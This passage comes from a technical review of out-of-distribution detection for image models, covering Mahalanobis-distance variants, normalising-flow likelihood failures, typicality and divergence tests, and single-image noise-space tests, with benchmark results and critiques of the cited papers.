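Normalisation alone did better than the relative distance in every column, and slightly better than the two combined. For ConvNeXtV2-B, the relative distance did worse than the original distance on all three of the more distant datasets, as one would expect if it discards useful directions. The best method here still missed almost half of the SSB-hard images.

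### Outliers in the training codes

A few unusual training images can inflate the covariance in some directions, and OOD codes that lie in those directions then look closer than they should. To reduce this effect, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, change the covariance for every incoming code. They first normalise all codes to length 1 and find the residual space, which contains the directions in which the training codes vary least. If $g$ is the part of the new code in this space, they replace $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ in the distance by

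$$(\hat\Sigma - gg^\top)^{-1}.$$

Limiting the change to the residual space is meant to protect the directions that carry most of the information about the classes.

Guo and colleagues explain that subtracting $gg^\top$ reduces the variance along $g$ and makes the distance more sensitive in that direction. This is true if $p = g^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}g$ is below 1. But they expect $p$ to be far above 1, and then $\hat\Sigma - gg^\top$ has a negative eigenvalue, as if the variance in some direction were negative, and the correction lowers the distance. Let $a$ be the class mean minus the rest of the code, $z-g$, and write $q = a^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}a$ and $s = g^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}a$. The squared distance then works out as

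$$q - 1 - \frac{(s-1)^2}{p-1}.$$

Doubling the length of $g$ doubles $s$ and quadruples $p$, so the distance hardly changes when both are large. The score therefore depends on the direction of the residual part but only weakly on its length. This looks more like a second normalisation than a correction for outliers.

It would also explain why the adjusted scores varied less and overlapped less in Guo and colleagues' example, which used a CIFAR-100 classifier with house numbers as OOD images. They report that the method beat earlier detectors in most comparisons on two CIFAR and five ImageNet classifiers. Because the method normalises the codes first, Mahalanobis++ is a fairer baseline for it than Lee's original distance.

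### Comparison with other detectors

Whether Mahalanobis distance is a good choice depends heavily on the classifier. In Müller and Hein's comparison on ImageNet, the normalised version had the lowest miss rate for 30 of the 44 classifiers. Its miss rate averaged 34.9 per cent, 7 points lower than that of ViM, the best method not based on Mahalanobis distance. ViM combines the logits with the size of a code's residual part.

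Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, got less favourable results with smaller images. They compared 22 scores on classifiers trained on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some of the classifiers were VGG-13 networks, an older convolutional design, which they trained in three ways. The others were ViTs fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data in the code space of CLIP, a separate model of images and text. For each group, they identified the scores statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

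Normalisation improved Mahalanobis distance in 93 per cent of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61 per cent on ViTs, but even the normalised version was rarely in the leading group. On VGG-13, simple scores computed from the logits did best for near OOD images. For far OOD images, the leading scores included the cosine similarity between a code and the class means, and the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. On ViTs, the leading groups mostly contained scores that measure how badly a low-dimensional description of the training codes fits the new code. The original Mahalanobis distance was in some leading groups for far OOD images on VGG-13, but mainly with one of the three training methods.

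Removing low-variance directions before computing the distance also helped. On VGG-13, it improved the original Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, which fits the idea that badly estimated small variances cause many of its errors. Even with this change, the distance did not reach the leading group.

The results were quite different on ImageNet. Across 47 classifiers, the normalised distance was the best score in 34 per cent of comparisons, more often than any other, and the original in 6 per cent. This agrees with Müller and Hein, who also found smaller benefits from normalisation on CIFAR-100 and suggested that variations in length cause less trouble at that scale.

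Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would work, using only the geometry of the training codes. They used eight measures of neural collapse, the tendency of each class's codes to contract around their mean while the class means spread out symmetrically. A predictor fitted on VGG-13 produced good shortlists of scores for ResNet-18, another convolutional network. For the ImageNet classifiers and the fine-tuned ViTs, its shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same size.

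## Normalising flows whose codes look Gaussian for unfamiliar data

Mahalanobis distance uses a Gaussian fitted to a classifier's codes after training. With a normalising flow, the Gaussian is chosen before training, and training pushes the codes of familiar images towards $N(0, I)$. In theory, no other population of images can then have codes with that distribution, yet the codes of many unfamiliar datasets have passed a test of normality.

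### How training makes the codes Gaussian

A flow $f$ turns an image $x$ into a code $z = f(x)$, and it can also run backwards. To generate an image, one draws $z$ from $N(0, I)$ and computes $f^{-1}(z)$. This procedure gives every image a probability density,

$$\log p(x) = \log \phi(z) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $\phi$ is the density of $N(0, I)$. The first term falls as the code gets longer. The second measures how much the flow stretches the space around $x$. Training maximises the average of $\log p(x)$, the log-likelihood, over the training images. Shrinking all the codes towards the origin would raise the first term but lower the second, so training has to balance the two.

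Maximising the average log-likelihood is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training distribution to the model. The KL divergence $KL(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A smooth invertible map leaves it unchanged, because the map multiplies both densities by the same factor. If images with distribution $q$ have codes with distribution $q_Z$, then

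$$KL(q_Z\,\|\,N(0,I)) = KL(q\,\|\,p).$$

For a perfectly trained flow, $p$ is the distribution of familiar images, so their codes follow $N(0, I)$ exactly and the codes of any different population do not. The equation applies only to populations, because any single code could be a draw from $N(0, I)$. It also does not determine whether unfamiliar codes will differ in mean, spread, correlation or shape.

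### House numbers with higher likelihoods than photographs

Flagging images with a low likelihood, the obvious way to detect distribution shift, had failed badly in earlier experiments described in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). Glow, then a leading flow for images, gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. The same happened with MNIST's handwritten digits when the training images were FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tried on a FashionMNIST model. Yet samples from the CIFAR-10 flow never looked like house numbers.

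Gaussian codes lie in a thin shell, so a code can have high density and still have a negligible chance of being sampled. Suppose that unfamiliar codes have 768 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. Their squared length averages 622 instead of 768, so their log density is about 73 higher on average than that of familiar codes. Fewer than one familiar code in ten thousand would be that short.

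### What flow codes retain from images

Short codes are only part of the explanation, because the stretching term also contributes to the likelihood. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the layers that produce it. Glow and RealNVP, an earlier flow, consist largely of coupling layers. Such a layer divides its input into two parts, copies $x_a$ unchanged, and replaces $x_b$ with

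$$(x_b + t(x_a)) \odot e^{s(x_a)},$$

where a neural network computes $s$ and $t$ from $x_a$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer's contribution to the stretching term is the sum of the entries of $s$. Large values of $s$ raise the likelihood, but they also lengthen the code unless $t(x_a)$ nearly cancels $x_b$. The likelihood is therefore high when the network can predict one part of the image from the other.

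Many coupling layers split the image into two parts in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours of similar colour. Predicting a pixel from its neighbours works about as well for a digit as for a shirt. It works best in large patches of one colour, where Kirichenko and colleagues found especially large values of $s$.

They also trained a three-layer flow on clothing images, this time dividing each image into top and bottom halves. When they gave it digits, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the later layers reconstructed the hidden halves almost perfectly. They could do so because the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer recovered it. A network that has seen only clothing could hardly infer one half of a digit from the other.

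The resulting codes look like noise at first, but the outlines of the original image are visible in them. Part of the noise comes from the standard practice of adding a small random number to every pixel, which gives the same image a different code each time. After averaging 40 codes of one image, Kirichenko and colleagues could see its edges clearly.

They conclude that a flow's architecture affects OOD detection more than the likelihood objective does. The same kind of network can separate two datasets if trained explicitly to do so. Detection also improved when they restricted the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, or trained the flow on high-level features instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* likewise traces the failures to properties of image space rather than likelihood itself.

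### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues' remedy was to flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. For a batch of $M$ images, their statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its own samples. In practice they replaced $H$ with the average over the training images, which gave markedly better detection. To set the threshold, they drew many batches of size $M$ from held-out familiar images and took the 99th percentile of the statistic.

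With $M = 1$, the test flags a single image if its log-likelihood is far from the average. If the model is $N(0, I)$, the statistic is $\frac12\left|\,\|x\|^2 - d\,\right|$, which measures how far the input is from the shell of radius $\sqrt{d}$.

Nalisnick and colleagues compared their test with an annulus method, which uses only the distance of a flow's codes from the shell and ignores the stretching term. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that each method flagged with Glow as the flow. Both methods flagged 1 to 4 per cent of familiar batches. The notMNIST dataset consists of letters in many typefaces.

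| Trained on | Tested on | Typicality, $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ | Annulus, $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 19 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 | 3 | 15 | 57 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 |

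The annulus method never detected the digits, even in batches of 25, so their codes were apparently no further from the shell than the codes of clothing. This suggests that the digits' high likelihood comes mainly from the stretching term, as one would expect from Kirichenko and colleagues' account.

The typicality test reduces each batch to one average, so it cannot detect a dataset whose average likelihood matches that of the training data, however large the batch. For a flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value. The CIFAR average was closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces was, so any threshold that flagged the CIFAR images would also have flagged the faces. With a CIFAR-10 flow, the test flagged only about 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 batches at $M = 150$.

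Such an overlap is also easy to create deliberately. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) doubled the contrast of the house numbers, and the likelihoods then coincided with those of CIFAR-10. They also defeated the annulus method by rescaling the codes of digits and letters to length $\sqrt{768}$, exactly on the shell. When they ran the flow backwards from these codes, it still produced clear digits and letters.

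### Unfamiliar codes that pass a normality test

Since neither likelihood nor length was reliable, Zhang and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of the codes. They trained Glow on FashionMNIST, SVHN and CelebA, and used an existing Glow model for CIFAR-10. They applied the generalised Shapiro–Wilk test to 2,000 codes from each of many datasets. For all four flows, the test did not reject normality for the codes of the familiar data, with p-values between 0.61 and 0.95.

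Of the 39 combinations of a flow and an unfamiliar dataset in the results, 31 also passed the normality test, with p-values above 0.05. The table shows some of them.

| Flow trained on | Codes of | $W$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.9989 | 0.25 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.9994 | 0.84 |
| | ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.9977 | 0.005 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.9985 | 0.07 |
| | Images of a single grey level | 0.9992 | 0.59 |
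| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.9943 | below 0.001 |
| | CIFAR-10 at 12% contrast | 0.9995 | 0.88 |
| | CelebA | 0.9336 | below 0.001 |
| | CelebA at 8% contrast | 0.9993 | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the codes of unfamiliar images tend to look Gaussian when those images vary no more than the training images. They acknowledge one exception, but there are four by their own classification of the datasets. Several sets of random noise that vary more than the training images also passed the normality test.

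These results are consistent with the theory that only familiar codes can follow $N(0, I)$, because the generalised Shapiro–Wilk test is an any-Gaussian test and ignores differences in mean and covariance. Zhang and colleagues found stronger correlations between coordinates for the unfamiliar data in every case they tried. A correlated Gaussian passes an any-Gaussian test but fails a test against $N(0, I)$. Kirichenko and colleagues' pictures help to explain the correlations, since an edge that survives in the code affects many neighbouring coordinates together.

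For example, suppose that 768 standard Gaussian coordinates form 384 pairs, with a correlation of 0.3 within each pair. An any-Gaussian test cannot detect the correlations, and because the average squared length is still 768, the annulus method has little to detect either. Yet the divergence from $N(0, I)$ is

$$-\frac{384}{2}\log(1-0.3^2) \approx 18,$$

which is large enough that anyone who knew the pairs could tell the two distributions apart from a single code, with an AUROC above 0.999.

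The mean and covariance of the codes of unfamiliar images also contained recognisable information about those images. Zhang and colleagues took a flow trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs and fitted a Gaussian to its codes for notMNIST. They then drew new codes from this Gaussian and decoded them, which produced blurred images in the style of the notMNIST letters.

The p-values overstate the evidence that the codes are Gaussian, because classical tests lose much of their power when whitening 768 coordinates requires estimating about 295,000 variances and covariances from only 2,000 codes. Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on VAEs whose codes had only 8 to 32 coordinates, and every unfamiliar dataset failed. The lower dimension may explain part of the difference in results, though the models also differ in other ways.

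The pixel noise may also make codes look more Gaussian. There are at most 256 different images of a single grey level, too few to give 768-dimensional codes an invertible covariance matrix. Random noise presumably accounted for most of the directions in which these codes varied, and whitening magnified it to the same scale as the other variation. Each coordinate combines noise from many pixels, and such sums are close to Gaussian. This would also explain why lowering the contrast of CelebA was enough to make its codes pass as Gaussian, since lower contrast shrinks the differences between images relative to the noise. Zhang and colleagues were still investigating the cause.

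### A detector based on the mean and covariance

Fortunately, Zhang and colleagues' detector does not need unfamiliar codes to be Gaussian. It estimates the mean $\tilde\mu$ and covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ of a batch of codes, and computes the divergence of the corresponding Gaussian from $N(0, I)$:

$$\frac12\left(-\log|\tilde\Sigma| + \mathrm{tr}(\tilde\Sigma) + \|\tilde\mu\|^2 - d\right).$$

In terms of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\tilde\Sigma$, this is half the sum of $\lambda_i - 1 - \log\lambda_i$, plus $\|\tilde\mu\|^2/2$. Each eigenvalue contributes zero if it equals 1 and a positive amount otherwise, so the score rises if the codes are too spread out, too concentrated or correlated. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the smallest divergence from $N(0, I)$, so the formula, computed with the true mean and covariance, is a lower bound on the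 divergence of non-Gaussian codes.

A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates is not invertible when estimated from a small batch. Zhang and colleagues therefore split each code into its 48 channels of 4 × 4 positions and treat each channel as a separate vector of 16 coordinates. A batch of $m$ images then provides $48m$ vectors, so even one image is enough for an invertible 16 × 16 covariance.

They also tried vectors of 48 coordinates, one for each position, but these worked less well for small batches. They attribute this to neighbouring positions being correlated in similar ways across channels. A simpler explanation is that one image provides only 16 such vectors, too few to estimate an invertible 48 × 48 covariance matrix.

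Estimation error raises the score even for perfectly Gaussian codes. With 48 independent vectors from $N(0, I)$ in 16 dimensions, the score averages about 1.8 instead of zero. The threshold therefore has to be set using scores from familiar batches of the same size.

The table compares this detector with the typicality test. The figures are AUROCs for batches of 5 and 10 images.

| Trained on | OOD images | Divergence, 5 | Typicality, 5 | Divergence, 10 | Typicality, 10 |
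|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 1.000 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| | SVHN, contrast doubled | 1.000 | 0.335 | 1.000 | 0.272 |
| | ImageNet | 0.900 | 0.992 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| | ImageNet at 30% contrast | 0.720 | 0.409 | 0.743 | 0.320 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.072 | 1.000 | 0.017 |

The new detector did far better than the typicality test when Zhang and colleagues had adjusted the images' contrast to make the likelihoods overlap. On unaltered images, with the CIFAR-10 flow, the typicality test was slightly better at detecting SVHN and clearly better at detecting ImageNet. The two methods use different evidence, so it would be reasonable to run both.

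The very low typicality scores for CelebA should be interpreted with some caution. Zhang and colleagues note that their flow gave different likelihoods to training and held-out faces, which makes the comparison unfair to the typicality test. The likelihoods of the CIFAR images were closer to the training average than those of the held-out faces, and larger batches only made this clearer.

The typicality test, which averages likelihoods over a batch, also did poorly when the OOD data were mixed. With the CIFAR-10 flow and batches of five, its AUROC was at least 0.986 for SVHN or CelebA alone but fell to 0.608 when half the OOD images came from each, presumably because one dataset raised the average likelihood and the other lowered it. The divergence detector's AUROC on the mixed data was 0.982.

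CIFAR-100 remained difficult to detect with the CIFAR-10 flow, where the divergence detector had an AUROC of only about 0.70 for batches of 200. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the flow, which had not learned the training distribution well enough to generate convincing CIFAR-10 images. A simpler statistic, the standard deviation of all the correlations between coordinates, had an AUROC above 0.90 for batches of 250.

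Detection was harder still for single images. This case matters because, as Kirichenko and colleagues object, batches in practice are seldom entirely familiar or entirely OOD. With the CIFAR-10 flow, the divergence detector had an AUROC of 0.826 for SVHN and 0.541 for CIFAR-100. With a flow trained on SVHN, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 0.989, but it fell to 0.725 when the CIFAR-10 images had only 12 per cent contrast. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) takes a different approach to single inputs.

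The "divergence guarantee" in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper is also weaker than it sounds, so the case for the detector rests on the experiments. They argue that the divergence between two datasets must be large because no image belongs to both. By that reasoning, the training and test images of CIFAR-10 would also have a large divergence. The theoretical equality applies to the complete code, which has 3,072 coordinates for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. The detector uses only the 768 from the flow's last stage, and discarding coordinates can reduce the divergence but never increase it.

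### Projected tests and code lengths

In *Revisiting flow generative models for Out-of-distribution detection*, Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022) make no assumption about the distribution of unfamiliar codes. They project a batch of flow codes onto random directions and apply a one-dimensional test, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, to each projection. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, over all points, between the proportion of values below a point and the proportion expected under $N(0, 1)$. They do not whiten the batch, so this is a fixed-Gaussian test. A two-sample version compares the projections with those of familiar codes, so it can be used even when a flow's familiar codes are not quite Gaussian.

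Random slices detect some kinds of correlation better than others. In the example with 384 correlated pairs, the variance of a random slice typically differs from 1 by only about 1.5 per cent, because the contributions of the pairs largely cancel. Detecting that difference with one slice would take roughly half a million codes. The test is more sensitive to a change in the overall scale of the codes, which affects every slice, and to correlations that concentrate much of the variance in a few directions.

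Another approach models the covariance directly but penalises complicated descriptions of it. Abolfazli, Amirani and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding*, use the fact that a probability model can compress data. If a model gives a batch probability $P$, an efficient code based on it needs about $-\log_2 P$ bits. They compute this code length under the reference Gaussian, then check whether another model can encode the batch in fewer bits, counting the bits needed to specify that model.

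One group of alternatives consists of Gaussians in which many pairs of coordinates are independent given all the others, so relatively few covariances are free. Another alternative models only the squared lengths of the codes, using a gamma distribution, which includes the chi-squared distribution as a special case. The procedure combines the alternatives into one description length and classifies the batch as OOD if this is shorter than the reference description length by more than a threshold.

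The penalty is needed because a flexible alternative can fit random variation in any batch. Abolfazli and colleagues claim that the smallest detectable divergence grows almost linearly with the number of free parameters, but their formula is a difference between two chi-squared quantiles, which grows only as the square root of that number. Simple alternatives still have an advantage, but a smaller one than linear growth would give them.

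They tested the method on Glow codes of handwritten digits, using small alterations to the images as the shift. They estimated the reference covariance from the training data instead of assuming $N(0, I)$ for familiar codes, because they found this safer. The table gives AUROCs for three of the alterations.

| Alteration | Coding, 50 images | Typicality, 50 | Coding, 200 images | Typicality, 200 |
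|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom factor 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.000 | 0.502 | 1.000 | 0.510 |
| Zoom factor 1 to 1.1 | 0.788 | 0.944 | 0.911 | 0.980 |
| Brightness factor 0.2 to 1 | 0.883 | 0.430 | 0.949 | 0.315 |

On digits with altered brightness, the typicality test got worse as the batches grew. As with CelebA, a likely cause is that the altered digits were closer to the training average than the held-out familiar digits were. Abolfazli and colleagues attribute scores below 0.5 to high likelihoods for OOD data, but this is less likely because the typicality test flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones.

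The coding method did as well or better on eight of the nine alterations, but the test conditions made it easy to estimate a covariance. The method's matrix inversions were unreliable in high dimensions, so Abolfazli and colleagues reduced the digits from 28 × 28 to 8 × 8 pixels, leaving only 64 coordinates.

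## Testing one input at a time in the noise space of a flow

Most detectors based on flow codes need a batch of images, because each image provides only one draw from a distribution in thousands of dimensions. *The Signal in the Noise*, by Philipp Bomatter, Jack Geary and Henry Gouk, avoids the need for a batch by treating the coordinates of a single code as the sample. If a code follows $N(0, I)$, its coordinates are independent draws from $N(0, 1)$. A 32 × 32 colour image has a code with $D = 3{,}072$ coordinates, so one image is enough to test whether they look standard Gaussian and whether they look independent.

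The codes come from a continuous normalising flow, a network that returns a velocity for every point and time. A noise vector that follows these velocities from time 0 to time 1 becomes an image. One trains the network by drawing a noise vector $z$, a training image $x$ and a random time $t$, and fitting its output at the point $(1-t)z + tx$ to $x - z$. Following the velocities backwards from an image gives its code. The detector uses only this code and does not need the likelihood.

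### The Anderson–Darling statistic

To test whether the coordinates are standard Gaussian, Bomatter and colleagues sort them into $z_{(1)} \le \cdots \le z_{(D)}$. Let $\Phi(v)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $v$, and write $u_i = \Phi(z_{(i)})$. The Anderson–Darling statistic is then

$$S_{\mathrm{AD}} = -D - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(2i-1)\,\ln\big[u_i\,(1-u_{D+1-i})\big].$$

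It is easier to understand as an integral,

$$S_{\mathrm{AD}} = D\int\frac{(F_D(v)-\Phi(v))^2}{\Phi(v)(1-\Phi(v))}\,d\Phi(v),$$

where $F_D(v)$ is the share of coordinates at or below $v$. The denominator is small in the tails, so the statistic gives extra weight to discrepancies there.

For thousands of independent standard Gaussian coordinates, $S_{\mathrm{AD}}$ averages about 1 and exceeds 2.5 about 5 per cent of the time. It would average between 9 and 10 if the coordinates had a standard deviation of 0.9, and about 16 if they all had a mean of 0.1. The test does not whiten the coordinates, so it is a fixed-Gaussian test.

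### The power spectrum

The order of the coordinates does not affect the Anderson–Darling statistic, so it cannot show whether neighbouring coordinates are related. For this, the detector takes the Fourier transform of the code, which splits it into waves of different frequencies, and computes the power (squared size) of each wave. The statistic is the coefficient of variation of the powers, their standard deviation divided by their mean:

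$$S_{\mathrm{CV}} = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{PSD}}}{\mu_{\mathrm{PSD}}}.$$

White noise, a sequence of uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, has the same expected power at every frequency. If the noise is Gaussian, the real and imaginary parts of nearly every Fourier coefficient are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. The power is the sum of their squares and has an exponential distribution, so the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean is 1. Correlations concentrate the power in some frequencies and raise the ratio above 1. Multiplying the code by a constant does not change the ratio.

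The statistic also has a simple expression in terms of correlations. Let $\hat\rho_l$ be the correlation between the code and a copy of itself moved along by $l$ places, with the end wrapping round to the beginning and without subtracting the mean. Parseval's theorem then gives

$$S_{\mathrm{CV}}^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{D-1}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}.$$

For white noise, each of the 3,071 terms averages about 1/3,072, and again the total is about 1.

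Because the test sums over every distance, it can detect correlation at any distance but is not very sensitive to correlation at just one. The standard error of $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ is about 0.026 for 3,072 independent coordinates. A correlation of 0.2 between adjacent coordinates, with none at longer distances, would raise the statistic to about 1.08, or three standard errors above 1. In a test of that correlation alone, it would be eleven standard errors above 0.

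### Combining the statistics and setting the threshold

The two statistics have different scales, so the detector converts each to a quantile, which is the share of familiar calibration images with an equal or lower value. The score is the larger of the two quantiles. An image therefore gets a high score if either statistic is unusually high.

The combined score has to be calibrated separately from the individual statistics. If the two statistics were independent, a familiar image would have a 9.75 per cent chance of exceeding the 95th percentile on at least one of them. Bomatter and colleagues split the calibration images in half, using one half to estimate the quantiles of each statistic and the other to estimate the distribution of the combined score. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the actual false-alarm rate closely followed the intended one.

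Their theorem gives a much weaker guarantee. With $n$ calibration images and an intended false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the true rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\alpha + \frac{4\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)} + \sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With the 5,000 images held out for calibration and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is 14.6 percentage points, so the actual rate could be nearly 20 per cent when the intended rate is 5 per cent. Reducing the fraction to one percentage point would take about a million images.

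The bound is too pessimistic. Once the quantiles are set from the first half, the score is a fixed function of the image. Errors in the quantiles can make the score less useful, but they cannot make a new familiar image rank higher among the second half. When a threshold is set from the ranks of 2,500 images for an intended rate of 5 per cent, the true rate typically differs from 5 per cent by less than half a percentage point. As with the rank-based p-values for Mahalanobis distance, the familiar codes need not be Gaussian.

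### Results on datasets and corruptions

Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow on each of three datasets and tested each flow on the other two datasets. They compared their detector with likelihood, the typicality test and DoSE (Density of States Estimation). DoSE fits a density curve to each of three statistics of the training images: the likelihood, the density of the code and the stretching term. The table gives AUROCs for single images.

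| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Noise-space test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The improvement is large wherever likelihood fails. The confidence intervals for the new test are narrow, at most about 0.007 on either side, but they account only for variation in the choice of test images. Training another flow might change the results by more. The evaluation also omits CIFAR-100, where Zhang and colleagues' detector did little better than chance on single images.

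The new test did not score plain images systematically higher or lower, while the likelihood-based scores depended strongly on how well an image compresses. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiment, most of the new test's 150 highest-scoring images were house numbers. The other methods gave their highest scores mainly to familiar photographs.

The changes in CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, are less drastic. The new test's average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It did better than DoSE on 11 corruptions, equally well on one and worse on seven. It detected JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.65) and pixelation (0.95 against 0.59) far better, but did worse on three of the four kinds of added noise, which DoSE detected almost perfectly.

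The lowest AUROCs were 0.60 for changes of contrast and 0.64 for fog. Zhang and colleagues had also found that lowering the contrast of unfamiliar images made their codes harder to distinguish. Anderson–Darling was better at detecting changes of brightness, while the power spectrum was better at detecting motion blur and pixelation. Taking the larger quantile also worked better than combining the statistics with DoSE's method, which lowered the AUROC for SVHN from 0.946 to 0.915.

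### The same figures without a neural network

These results look less impressive next to an older test of the same kind. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues treated an image as a sequence of numbers. They subtracted the best linear prediction of each number from the earlier ones, then divided the error by its standard deviation. This is whitening with the mean and covariance of the training images. The resulting sequence is uncorrelated for familiar images, but may be correlated for others because the predictions don't fit them.

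To look for remaining correlations, they used the Box–Pierce statistic,

$$Q = D\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

which is almost the same sum as in the power-spectrum statistic. They included only distances that correspond to vertical steps in the image, because the correlations at other distances mostly add noise.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this linear test had an AUROC of 0.95 for SVHN and 0.67 for CelebA. With CelebA as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.90 for CIFAR-10 and 0.99 for SVHN. All four figures are within about 0.01 of the continuous flow's. *The Signal in the Noise* does not include the linear test among its baselines, so it is unclear what the flow adds on these datasets. The flow might add more on CIFAR-10-C, for which Wang and colleagues report no results.

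Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mostly test low-level differences between images, such as texture, and barely test whether a detector recognises unfamiliar objects. They also tried predictions from a deep network that generates images pixel by pixel. This raised the AUROC for CelebA to 0.97 but lowered it for SVHN to 0.83. The CelebA result isn't directly comparable with the flow's 0.671. The plain likelihood of their network already scored 0.88 on CelebA, so the model or the image preparation must account for part of the difference.

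### Constant backgrounds and resized images

The images with the highest Anderson–Darling values had large patches of constant background, which remained visible in their codes. Some were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Calibration keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, but the false alarms fall disproportionately on photographs with plain backgrounds. Anyone using the test where such photographs are common would have to check their false-alarm rate separately.

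Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the cause is the architecture of their network, a UNet, which consists largely of convolutions. A convolution performs the same operation at every position, so the network computes nearly equal velocities well inside a patch of equal pixels. Those pixels could then stay nearly equal all the way back to the code.

This is probably not the whole explanation. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) generated images from known noise using diffusion models, which remove noise in many steps. They then ran the process backwards using DDIM inversion and compared the recovered codes with the original noise. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the recovered values had a standard deviation of 0.34 in plain areas and 0.46 elsewhere, compared with 1 for the original noise. A transformer model showed the same pattern, with 0.43 and 0.54, as did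 models trained by flow matching.

They traced much of the problem to numerical error. DDIM inversion uses the network's output at the current point to approximate its output at the next, and in plain areas of an image most of the error accumulates in the first tenth of the steps. The continuous flow in *The Signal in the Noise* uses a more accurate solver, so numerical error may matter less there. Staniszewski and colleagues reduced the correlations by replacing the first steps with added random noise. In a detector, the added noise might also hide the traces that reveal unfamiliar images.

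Resizing can make detection look much easier than it is. CelebA photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so comparing them requires shrinking the former or enlarging the latter. Enlarging blurs the images, and a detector can separate the datasets by the blur alone. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector by Heng and colleagues whose AUROC for these two datasets fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the CelebA images instead.

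An experiment in *Accelerating Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems through Shortcut Sampling* (2023) on 100 ImageNet photographs and versions of them downscaled by factors of 2, 4 and 8 supports this explanation. The noise predicted during inversion departed further from a standard Gaussian as the downscaling increased. The AUROC of 0.671 that Bomatter and colleagues obtained for CelebA after shrinking the faces is therefore more credible than a nearly perfect score on enlarged images.

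### Where an unfamiliar image can land

Bomatter and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their test. A flow preserves probability, so images that are very improbable under the familiar distribution must have codes in a region that is very improbable under $N(0, I)$. They conclude that these codes will not look like typical noise.

The conclusion does not follow, because about 95 per cent of the probability of $N(0, I)$ belongs to codes that pass the test at the 5 per cent level, and a region with a probability of one in a billion can easily fit among them. Such a region would be improbable only because it is small. Even with a perfect flow, every image in an unfamiliar population could therefore pass both tests.

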